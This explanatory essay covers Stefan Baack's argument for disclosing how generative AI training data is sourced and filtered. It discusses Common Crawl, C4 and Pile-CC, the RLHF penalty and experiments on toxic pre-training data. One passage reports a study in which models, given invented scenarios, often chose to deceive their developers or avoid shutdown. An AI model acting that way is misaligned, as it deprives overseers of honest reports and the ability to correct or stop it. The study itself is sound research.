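# Stefan Baack's case for training-data transparency in generative AI

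## Who Stefan Baack is and what he argues

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT write text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Most of them run on a large language model (LLM), which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large collection of existing text. The text that the collection's makers include and exclude affects what the model can do and what it gets wrong. Developers differ widely in how much they tell the public about these choices. Training-data transparency is the public disclosure of where a model's training data comes from and how the developer selected and filtered it.

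Stefan Baack, a media researcher, has argued since 2023 for transparency about the data used to train generative AI. He reasons that people make consequential choices when they assemble this data, and that outsiders can hardly hold anyone accountable for choices they cannot see. He does not argue that disclosure alone makes a model fair or safe.

### Career and writings

Baack studied journalism before he turned to AI. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Stefan Baack* page, he earned his doctorate at the University of Groningen on data journalism (reporting based on data analysis) and civic tech (roughly, software that helps citizens deal with public institutions). He then did research at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. He has held a postdoctoral post at the University of Amsterdam since 2026 and an associate post at the Weizenbaum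 Institute, a German institute for research on digital society, since 1 July 2026.

In his doctoral thesis, Baack studied how journalists and civic technologists "use and imagine data", and he brought much the same question to AI. In a statement about his background in the conference paper *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) describes his research as mostly qualitative, based on interviews and ethnography. He is strongest on what the people behind a dataset wanted from it. He relies on what developers have published for the mechanics of training, and one of his technical points is now dated.

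His main texts and talks on the subject are these:

- August 2023: *The human decisions that shape generative AI*, an explainer for general readers on the Mozilla blog.
- 6 February 2024: *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla report on Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages from which many LLM developers draw.
- 29 May 2024: a talk with the same title at the re:publica conference.
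- June 2024: the conference paper on Common Crawl, for the ACM's yearly meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency.
- 13 January 2025: *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, a paper by 39 authors, Baack among them.
- 3 October 2025: *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a keynote with Kasia Odrozek at an online conference of the Open Source Initiative (2025).
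- June 2026: *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, a paper with Christo Buschek and Maty Bohacek on the test scores that AI companies choose to advertise.

Baack wrote everything up to June 2024 alone. The 2026 paper is not about training data, but it continues his earlier interest in what developers choose and why. Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks from 139 model releases in 2025 and found that 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements.

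### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the people involved

In the Mozilla explainer, Baack divides building a text generator into two phases. During pre-training, a model processes a very large amount of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. The text is unlabeled, so the model has to find the patterns by itself. There is also too much of it for people to read through, so developers use automatic tools to collect and filter it. The resulting model continues text and does little else. When asked "What is Mozilla?", in Baack's example, it may reply with "What is Firefox?", because one question is a plausible continuation of another.

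Fine-tuning is the later training that adapts the model to a task or to desired behaviour. OpenAI made ChatGPT by teaching a pre-trained model, GPT-3, to respond to instructions. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, came from a version of GPT-3 further trained on billions of lines of code.

Baack also distinguishes builders from data workers. Builders are the managers, coders, designers and others who decide how a model is made, including what it should be good at, how to trade performance against safety, and whom to hire and on what terms. Data workers write, label and rate the examples that builders feed to the model. Builders hire them directly or through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, often for precarious piecework.

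Builders make all the pre-training decisions, which Baack groups under size, purpose and values. Size covers how much data is enough and whether the builders want a modest model or a high place on the leaderboards. Purpose covers the products the model should support, since a collection heavy in legal documents teaches legal jargon and one heavy in code helps with programming. The questions about values are harder. Builders who use text from the open web must decide what counts as "clean", how much toxic material to tolerate and whose perspectives to keep. No automatic filter catches everything, and crude ones also remove material they shouldn't, so builders choosing a filter are also choosing which errors to accept. The word list behind C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, removes harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities along with the pornography.

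Data workers contribute mostly during fine-tuning. The usual technique when Baack wrote was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and his description of it roughly follows OpenAI's. Workers first write sample prompts with good answers, and the builders train the model on them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then produces several answers to each of a set of new prompts, and workers rank these from best to worst. The builders use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

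The workers supply the judgments, but they follow instructions that builders wrote. Baack asks whose values end up in the model this way, and he cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that fine-tuning follows the "stated preferences of a specific group of people". He also suspects that pay and working conditions influence how workers interpret their instructions, and therefore the data they produce.

### The argument

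Baack never numbers his steps, but the argument of the explainer runs as follows:

1. People choose the data and the filters. Automatic tools do the sorting, but builders pick the tools and set the thresholds.
2. Those choices shape what the model does and whom it serves. They influence which tasks it handles well, which prejudices it repeats and which groups barely appear in it.
3. Fine-tuning suppresses what pre-training put in, but does not remove it completely.
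4. Responsibility therefore cannot be divided between the maker of a base model and the firm that adapts it unless both phases are visible.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first step or, in general terms, the second, though the effect of any particular filter is much harder to establish. The argument depends most on the third. If fine-tuning could undo the effects of pre-training, the company selling a chatbot would be responsible for everything it wrote, and the data behind the base model would matter far less. Baack was writing against two assumptions common in 2023: that a large enough pre-trained model can be adapted to any language task, and that fine-tuning can contain whatever toxicity the model picked up. Together they justified taking huge amounts of web text with little filtering.

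In the fourth step of his argument, Baack asks whether the provider of the base model or the firm that fine-tuned it is to blame when a chatbot makes racist remarks. He leaves the question open, but claims that answering it requires better transparency and better interpretability, meaning better ways to find out why a model produces what it does.

An obvious objection to Baack's argument is that a legislature could simply make whoever sells a chatbot liable for its output, without requiring any disclosure. This would settle who pays for harm without identifying who caused it, and it would leave the seller answerable for a base model whose data it had no means of inspecting. Given this objection, I think Baack's argument holds only as an argument about finding and fixing the causes of harm, which is narrower than one about legal blame.

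### The penalty for drifting

Baack's technical reason for the third step comes from the last stage of RLHF. A model trained only to maximize its score from the reward model may produce gibberish that happens to score well. Builders guard against this by subtracting points when the model differs too much from an earlier version of itself. Baack infers that keeping the model close to that earlier version also preserves some of its toxicity.

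Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the technique, gives the usual formula. In slightly simplified notation, training maximises

$$r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over many prompts and answers. The terms are:

- $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$.
- $\pi$ is the model in training, written as the probability it assigns to each possible answer.
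- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen earlier version that does not change during this stage.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new model favours answers that the reference model considered unlikely.
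- $\beta$ is the coefficient. It sets the price of moving away from the reference model, an image from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026): a large $\beta$ keeps the model close, a small one lets it chase the reward.

The formula has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best possible model takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

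$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. To see what this implies for Baack's argument, suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model answers a certain prompt with an insult 10% of the time and politely the other 90%, and that the reward model scores the polite answer two points higher. With $\beta=1$, the ideal fine-tuned model still insults the user about 1.5% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, it does so about 0.2% of the time. The probability never reaches zero, because fine-tuning only multiplies it by a positive number.

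This comes close to proving "suppresses but does not remove", but it has limits. The formula guarantees that some trace remains, but not how large it is, and a trace of one in a billion would not trouble a regulator. Baack also describes the reference as the pre-trained model. Lambert writes that builders most often use the instruction-tuned model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes it as the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty therefore preserves whatever survived that earlier step, so the link to the raw pre-training data is less direct than the explainer implies. The link was stronger in one respect for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, because its builders also rewarded it for continuing to predict pre-training text well, to recover performance it had lost on standard language tests.

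The penalty has also become less common since 2023. Lambert still calls it the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026, but builders have dropped it from many newer recipes for models that reason at length or operate software tools. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 course lecture, Lambert gives GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples. These recipes rely on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, which are harder to game than a reward model.

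Without the penalty, the mechanism Baack described no longer applies, but his conclusion may still hold because he offered that mechanism as one reason among others. Lambert also points to work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model even when nothing forces it to. However, their experiments measured how well models kept old skills, not whether they kept old prejudices. Direct tests of finished models are needed to show whether fine-tuning leaves enough toxicity behind to matter.

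### What he asks developers to disclose

Baack's requests are spread over the explainer and the two 2024 texts on Common Crawl. Put together, they come to this:

- **Sources.** Developers should name the datasets that went into pre-training, including whether they used Common Crawl at all.
- **Crawls.** Common Crawl publishes its data as separate crawls, and builders combine several of them, so the name alone does not identify what a model learned from. Developers should state which crawls they took.
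- **Filtering steps.** They should document how they removed pages or passages, in enough detail for others to judge the method and choose between filtered versions.
- **Reasons.** They should explain why they filtered as they did, including what they counted as harmful and how much of it they accepted.

The last item is the least explicit of the four. It comes mainly from the explainer, where Baack asks builders what decisions guided the filtering. In the Mozilla report, he adds that statistics on the regions a dataset's content comes from would help outsiders judge the dataset.

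Baack wants AI builders to filter training data better and to explain more clearly how they filter it. In the conference paper, he asks them to look beyond pornography to other harmful material, without excluding the communities whose text simple word lists tend to remove. He accepts that what counts as harmful varies with place and time, but he does not think this excuses minimal effort. Because filtering well takes constant work, he proposes dedicated organisations that would filter Common Crawl publicly and keep revising their methods in response to criticism. He thinks builders who keep toxic text so that a model learns to recognise it should label it.

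Baack calls for interpretability because a complete list of sources and filters shows an outsider what went into a model, but not which part of the data produced a given answer. He asks for better ways to measure how individual datasets affect a model's behaviour. He mentions the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a shared testing tool from the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, as a step in that direction, and adds that interpretability research still has to advance. Until it does, someone with full access to the training data could find many likely sources for a chatbot's racist remark without being able to say which was responsible.

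## Common Crawl: what a disclosed source lets outsiders check

Common Crawl is a good test of how useful disclosure is, because anyone can download the archive. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion web pages and gains three to five billion more every month. When model builders disclose which crawls they used and how they filtered them, other people can look at the same pages, repeat the filtering and study what it removed.

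### The 2024 study

Baack studied what the people at Common Crawl value and how those values affect the models trained on its data. In mid-2023, when the organisation had three employees, he interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each. He examined 376 mailing-list threads from January 2020 to October 2023 and searched older threads back to 2011 by keyword. He also used the organisation's website, the engineer's slides, and published interviews with its founder Gil Elbaz and two former directors.

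Separately, he reviewed the papers on 47 text-generating LLMs released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them (64%) used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Most builders used a version that someone else had filtered, and the two most popular were C4 and Pile-CC.

The 64% is a minimum, because some builders disclosed too little for Baack to tell whether their models used Common Crawl. GPT-4 and Llama 2, among the best-known models of the period, are two of these models. If there are $k$ such models, the true share lies between $30/47$ and $(30+k)/47$, so each one raises the upper limit by about two percentage points.

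Baack notes that he interviewed no builders. His account of their filtering comes from their publications, which are a better guide to what they did than to why. One exception is BigScience, an international project to build an open model. Its members explained that they included Common Crawl partly because leaving it out would have made comparisons with earlier models unreliable, so builders were using the archive out of convention as well as need.

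### How much of GPT-3 came from Common Crawl

Baack writes that Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3. This is correct for the text OpenAI collected, about 82% of which came from Common Crawl. But OpenAI did not sample its sources in proportion to their size. *Paper Summary* (2024), a blog post on Baack's report, notes, citing the GPT-3 paper, that only 60% of the text sampled during training came from Common Crawl.

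The other sources made up 18% of the pool and 40% of the training mix. Dividing each share of the mix by the matching share of the pool shows how heavily OpenAI used each kind of text:

$$\frac{0.60}{0.82}\approx 0.73 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.40}{0.18}\approx 2.2$$

An average token from elsewhere therefore appeared in training about three times as often as one from Common Crawl. A builder could name every source and its size and still mislead outsiders about what the model was mostly trained on. Builders would also have to publish the mixing weights to avoid this, and none of Baack's requests explicitly covers those weights.

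### How pages get in

Common Crawl keeps a database of known web addresses, which contained about 25 billion entries in August 2023, and fetches three to five billion of them for each monthly crawl. Until 2016 it relied largely on lists of addresses donated by other organisations, such as the search engine startup blekko. Since 2017 it has ranked domains mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links from other domains.

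Baack explains the measure in words. The standard formula for the score of a domain $x$ is

$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from domain $y$ to domain $x$. A domain with no path to $x$ adds nothing. Take two invented domains, each reachable from five others. If the distances to the first are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, its score is $1+1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12=4$. If the distances to the second are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, its score is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac13+\tfrac13=2.5$. The first domain is more likely to enter the crawl, and the crawler will take more of its pages.

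Google's PageRank, by contrast, gives a link more weight when it comes from an important page. Common Crawl chose harmonic centrality because its staff consider it better at avoiding spam. They adjust the scores to favour addresses the crawler has never fetched or has not fetched recently, and they move the cutoff until the monthly quota is full. Even so, about half of each crawl consists of addresses from earlier crawls.

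The formula doesn't take into account what a page says, so a community whose sites few others link to will score low however good its writing is. If its members share their links only on Facebook, which blocks the crawler, Common Crawl may never discover the pages. English has an advantage, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites often serve it their English version. The New York Times and a growing number of other publishers also block the crawler.

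These gaps matter more than a bad filter because a builder can replace a filter. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no filter can recover a page that Common Crawl never fetched, and uses the crawler's published output to measure its coverage. Outsiders could not do this for a company's private crawl.

How much the missing pages affect a model depends on what one measures. Common Crawl cites *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), which found that leaving out sites that refuse crawlers makes almost no difference to a model's general knowledge. Baack is more concerned with whose language and perspectives a model reflects, and a test of general knowledge would hardly detect if some of those were missing.

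### What C4 and Pile-CC remove

Google made C4 in 2019 to train its T5 models. It uses only fixed rules, and the main ones are these:

1. Keep pages in English.
2. Within each page, keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark. This gets rid of most menus and buttons.
3. Discard very short texts and pages with curly brackets, which usually indicate computer code. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) lists both among the common rules for datasets of this kind. C4's makers also deleted Wikipedia's citation markers, according to *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025).
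4. Discard every page that contains a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", a crowdsourced list aimed mostly at pornography.
5. Remove duplicated text.

The fourth rule removed harmless LGBTQIA+ pages, as Dodge and colleagues documented in a 2021 audit that Baack cites. It removes any page that contains even one listed word, and the list includes words such as "sexuality", as *Paper Summary* notes, along with slurs that minorities have reclaimed. C4's rules also let through a lot of unwanted text, including thousands of machine-translated Japanese patents. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the English part of C4 as heavily skewed towards Wikipedia, patents and US news.

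Outsiders could find all this out because Google had published its rules and the word list, and the unfiltered pages were available for comparison. This is probably the best example in Baack's favour, although the audit did not stop builders from using C4.

EleutherAI made Pile-CC in 2020 for a larger training dataset called the Pile, and relied on a classifier instead of a word list:

1. Extract the text from the pages' HTML code. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made plain text, but EleutherAI found it too cluttered with menu items.
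2. Remove everything that is not in English.
3. Train a classifier to recognise text similar to OpenWebText2, a collection of the pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times by April 2020.
4. Keep the pages that resemble this collection closely enough, and set the threshold so that the result has the desired size.

Three upvotes show that a few Reddit users liked a link. Baack objects that most of these users were white and male, and that Reddit struggled for years with toxic communities whose favourite links probably ended up in the reference collection. EleutherAI's researchers wrote that they filtered their crawl data "to the size we needed", so the amount of text they wanted determined how good a page had to be. A stricter threshold would not necessarily have helped, because a classifier can select pages that only superficially resemble good writing.

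Both recipes are old by the field's standards, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most builders still use simple rules that remove only a little harmful content.

Disclosure varies much more. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model's developers started from 104 named crawls with 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist of web addresses removed about 1% of these, and 38.7 billion remained after an English filter with a stated threshold and several other rules. A reader can repeat this filtering and argue with it. The passage on safety filtering in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content but gives no thresholds or amounts, so a reader learns only that some filtering took place.

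### Whether the data leaves a lasting mark

Baack's technical argument that fine-tuning cannot erase the effects of pre-training relies on a penalty that many builders have since dropped, so experiments are now better evidence. In the best experiments, researchers pre-train otherwise identical models on different data, give them the same later training and compare the results.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did this with toxic text. They trained models with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on C4 and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%, while the amount of C4 stayed constant. The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic:

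- **Prompting** simply instructs the model to be respectful.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** is the first step of RLHF, here without the later ones.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.
- **Steering** shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minorities and other groups. Lower is better.

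| Treatment after pre-training | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic, though strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model representing toxicity more clearly internally, which makes it easier to suppress. The benefit from steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan and shrank beyond that.

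The result supports Baack's premise but undercuts some of his advice. Pre-training data clearly made a difference that later treatment did not erase, but it contradicted the assumption that removing more toxic text makes a model safer. Baack had allowed for this possibility, so he advised builders to label toxic text where keeping it works better than removing it.

Li and colleagues also tested annotation. In one method, they attached a toxicity score to each piece of training text and later prompted the model with a score of zero. This lowered the ToxiGen score to 22.0, but the score on a second test, Real Toxicity Prompts, fell only to 28.3, compared with 31.2 for the untreated clean model. Training on toxic data with weak steering did better on both tests, at 16.3 and 20.1. Labels may still help outsiders inspect a dataset, but on this evidence they are not the best way to train the model.

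Filtering seems to work differently for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. They could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

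One of the filters in this experiment avoids C4's mistake of relying on a word list alone. It sends any document that contains two or more listed terms to a classifier, which can decide to keep it. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, so the extra computation is hardly a reason to use only a word list. But experts have to be able to define what the filter should remove, which is easier for virology than for racism.

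O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no particular knowledge. This hypothesis fits both sets of results. It also means that filtering has the weakest support for behaviour like Baack's standard example, a chatbot's racist remark.

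Tendencies can nevertheless survive fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave models invented scenarios and asked them to choose between two actions, one of which developers would not want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the unwanted action 45% of the time. When documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training data, the rate fell to 9%. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to behave well, the two models' rates were 34% and 9%.

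In the same study, a model that had read extra stories about misbehaving AI started out worse than the ordinary model but ended up better after fine-tuning, much as the 4chan models did. So an outsider who knows only that a builder removed harmful text cannot infer that the finished model is safer. The amount and kind of text that remained and the later training also matter. This strengthens Baack's case for detailed disclosure more than his case for heavier filtering.

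Filtering for quality may also become less useful as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models learned better from filtered text, but larger ones, given enough training, predicted text best when trained on the whole sample. The researchers estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the unfiltered text could become the better training data at around $10^{30}$ computing operations. They did not test whether the models behaved well. If they are right, builders will eventually have no technical reason to remove most low-quality text, and what they still remove will be a decision about values, which is how Baack has always described filtering.

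### Common Crawl's case against curation

Common Crawl's staff deliberately leave hate speech in the archive. The director told Baack that a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in a country needs the pages that a curator would delete. The director thinks people who want to change what an LLM does should intervene "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". The policy also follows from Elbaz's reasons for founding Common Crawl. He left Google in 2007, worried that its data would give it a monopoly on innovation, and he wanted small companies to have similar material.

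Staff make an exception only for spam. In 2011, Common Crawl was unsure whether to remove even that, because someone building a spam filter would need examples. It now intervenes manually because networks of linked junk pages can trap the crawler and fill most of a crawl.

The director's argument is a strong defence of keeping hate speech in the archive, and the 4chan experiment strengthens it. It is a weaker defence of how Common Crawl selects pages, because a builder who can delete unwanted pages when using the archive still cannot add pages that the crawler never found. Baack therefore rejects the idea that the archive is neutral, and suggests that communities help to identify pages to crawl. He also asks the organisation to publicise the biases in its data and open up its governance.

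Because Common Crawl leaves filtering to its users, somebody else has to do it well. LLM builders made most of the popular filtered versions to train their own models, and they did not revise their methods after publication. Baack proposes that dedicated filtering organisations, which he calls intermediaries, take over this work. Several of them could serve different languages and cultures, so that filtering for everybody would no longer depend on one word list or one site's upvotes.

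Baack suggests that builders create or support these intermediaries, which raises a question about their independence. Builders would also need a reason to prefer a carefully filtered version of Common Crawl over one that gives better test scores. Intermediaries could work only with the pages that Common Crawl had fetched.

Common Crawl has since put more effort into languages. In 2026 it and several partners released CommonLID, a benchmark for language-identification tools. Common Crawl says the benchmark covers 109 languages. Better tools should help builders find the non-English pages already in the archive, but they do not change which pages the crawler selects.

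## Closed models, copyright and open datasets

Outsiders could criticise C4 and Pile-CC because Google and EleutherAI had published how they made the datasets. By the time Baack began writing about training data in 2023, the companies behind the best-known models were ceasing to publish such details.

### How disclosure declined

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it named the sources of the training text and gave each one's share of the mix. Meta was similarly open about the first LLaMA in February 2023, so Baack could report that Meta combined two filtered versions of Common Crawl because it found that this improved performance. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Meta released Llama 2 that July, but neither company named any of the training datasets.

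The leading companies still do not publish their training data. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) sort models by whether the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the data, and the pipeline (the code and documentation for producing the weights from the data). They count GPT-5, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 as fully closed. For Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3, only the weights are public. The models with all three public, such as Olmo, Pythia and Apertus, come mostly from nonprofits and universities.

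Closed developers disclose some information about their data. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a safety document released with the model, lists public web pages, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. It gives no names or amounts, so readers can't use it to answer even Baack's most basic question, whether the developers used Common Crawl.

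OpenAI justified withholding details about GPT-4 by pointing to competition and safety. In an interview that Baack (2024) cites, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong." Baack later suggested that companies such as OpenAI had been more open before ChatGPT in order to attract top researchers. If he is right, these companies had less to gain from openness once they had a famous product.

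The other common explanation is fear of lawsuits. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that both companies and public-interest projects now share less about their data, and that the threat of litigation is a common reason given. They treat this threat as one factor among several.

### What GPT-3's openness gave the New York Times

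The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. Its lawyers could build part of the case from public documents. According to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, the complaint cited Common Crawl as 60% of GPT-3's training mix, a figure from OpenAI's own paper. Because Common Crawl is also public, the Times could search the archive, where it counted at least 16 million unique records from its websites. The count made it hard to deny that GPT-3 was trained on Times articles, though it did not prove that the model learned from any particular article, because OpenAI had filtered the archive before training.

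The Times could not do the same for GPT-4 because OpenAI had kept the model's sources secret. It relied instead on examples of GPT-4 repeating Times articles almost word for word, so secrecy only partly protected OpenAI.

In this episode, disclosure let an outsider challenge a powerful company about a specific choice, which is what Baack wants from it. But it also gave other developers a reason not to list their sources, since doing so can expose them to similar challenges. Zingg and colleagues describe the general problem. Proving what went into a closed dataset is much harder than searching an open one for copyrighted or personal text, which anyone can do.

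OpenAI and Meta stopped disclosing their training data with GPT-4 and Llama 2, months before the Times sued, so its suit cannot explain the change. Legal risk may have played some part, because artists had sued makers of image generators by January 2023, but competition fits the timing better. Lawsuits better explain why the companies have not resumed disclosure.

### The Atlantic's investigation

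On 4 November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had given AI companies a "back door" to paywalled news, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*. According to a summary of the investigation by the trade publication PPC Land, many news sites send the full article to the browser before code checks whether the reader subscribes. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it saves the whole text. Reisner found millions of articles from papers such as the Times, The Economist and the Wall Street Journal.

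Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or uses any method designed to evade restrictions. This is compatible with Reisner's account, because the crawler used no special method to collect text that readers have to pay for.

The dispute about deletion is more damaging to Common Crawl. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, asked Common Crawl in July 2024 to remove its members' articles. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about 50% of this content had been removed. Reisner examined the archive's file records and found no sign that anyone had altered a content file since 2016. He also found that Common Crawl's search tool reported "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains in crawls where it should have found pages. At least one publisher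 had taken such a result to mean its articles were gone.

Skrenta denied lying to publishers. He said that nobody can edit the archive's files without breaking their integrity, so Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools. This confirms that the old articles stay in the files that AI builders download, which is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's letter. Reisner could establish all this because Common Crawl's files are public.

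### Attribution as a condition of use

In his Mozilla report, Baack proposed that Common Crawl make AI builders more open through its terms of use. It could require anyone who trains an LLM on its data to say so, much as a Creative Commons Attribution licence requires credit for a reused photograph. It could also require builders to document how they prevent their models from reproducing copyrighted text or giving harmful answers. Under the attribution rule, outsiders would learn only that a model used Common Crawl, not which crawls the builders took or how they filtered them.

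Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the report and did not plan to adopt the idea, because policing the archive's users was not Common Crawl's job: "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Common Crawl already prohibits users from republishing its data beyond what fair use allows, reselling access or using the data illegally. So Skrenta objects less to having terms than to enforcing another one. In June 2026, Skrenta's *Q2 2026 Update* supported giving publishers "greater visibility into how their content is used", which attribution would partly provide.

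Enforcement would nevertheless be difficult. Anyone can download the archive, and most builders in Baack's study used a version that somebody else had filtered, so the requirement would have to pass from Common Crawl to the maker of the filtered version and then to the builder. A Creative Commons licence can pass from user to user in this way because the copyright owner grants it, but Common Crawl doesn't own the pages it copies. Baack and colleagues explain that some jurisdictions give the compiler of a collection rights over its arrangement, as the EU does for databases, but never the right to relicense the texts. In the United States, Common Crawl would depend mainly on contract, which generally binds only the people who accepted it. New terms also wouldn't apply to copies that builders already have.

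In a later paper, Baack and his colleagues argue that dataset makers should set terms of use only if they have clear ways to enforce them. As it stands, his own suggestion does not meet this condition. It might still influence companies that take compliance seriously, and a breach that emerged during a lawsuit could be costly. But since the Times's complaint, attribution shows rights holders where to look, so the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to provide it.

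Large developers could also avoid the terms by crawling the web themselves or buying data. According to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, the Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused the software company Brave of selling scraped news to leading AI makers. Small builders depend on Common Crawl because they cannot afford these alternatives. Baack notes that the most open models tended to come from these smaller actors, so the rule would most burden the developers who are already more open.

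Publishers now want much more than attribution. *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* describes a 2026 letter in which the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, demanded that Common Crawl's terms forbid AI use altogether. Digital Content Next, another trade group, told Common Crawl in June to stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it had. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that some publishers are adding terms to their websites that allow crawling only for search, and plan to bill AI companies that ignore them. A ban on AI use might protect publishers better than attribution would, but it would also take the archive away from the open projects that disclose the most.

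### The 2025 paper on open datasets

If closed companies will not disclose, others can build datasets that are open from the start. On 11 June 2024, Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together 30 researchers and practitioners to work out how. Baack was one of four project leads on the paper that followed, and its recommendations are a joint position. Its authors sort open datasets into three tiers, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

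| Tier | What the makers provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough documentation to rebuild a similar dataset | mC4, a multilingual relative of C4 |
| 2 | The same, and a free download | The Pile |
| 3 | The same, and only texts that anyone may reuse, change and share | Common Pile |

A dataset can easily look more open than it is. The open licence on Dolma, a large collection from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, covers the collection but not the texts in it. Baack and colleagues therefore put Dolma in the second tier, although many people believe it is openly licensed.

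All three tiers require reproducibility, one of the paper's seven principles. Developers should justify every step of collecting and filtering, and publish the tools and source code so that others can repeat the work. If they employed data workers, they should describe how they recruited them and the workers' conditions and instructions. This goes further than Baack had asked for when writing alone. With the code, anyone can run a filter instead of relying on a written description, which can omit details that change the result.

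The authors admit that two of their principles can conflict: reproducibility and people's ability to withdraw their data. Suppose a lab trains a model on a dataset in January, and 5,000 writers then have their texts removed. A second lab that repeats the training in June cannot be sure whether a different result comes from its methods or from the missing texts. The dataset's makers could keep the January version for comparison, but the writers' texts would then remain available. Common Crawl has the same problem with its files, which cannot be edited.

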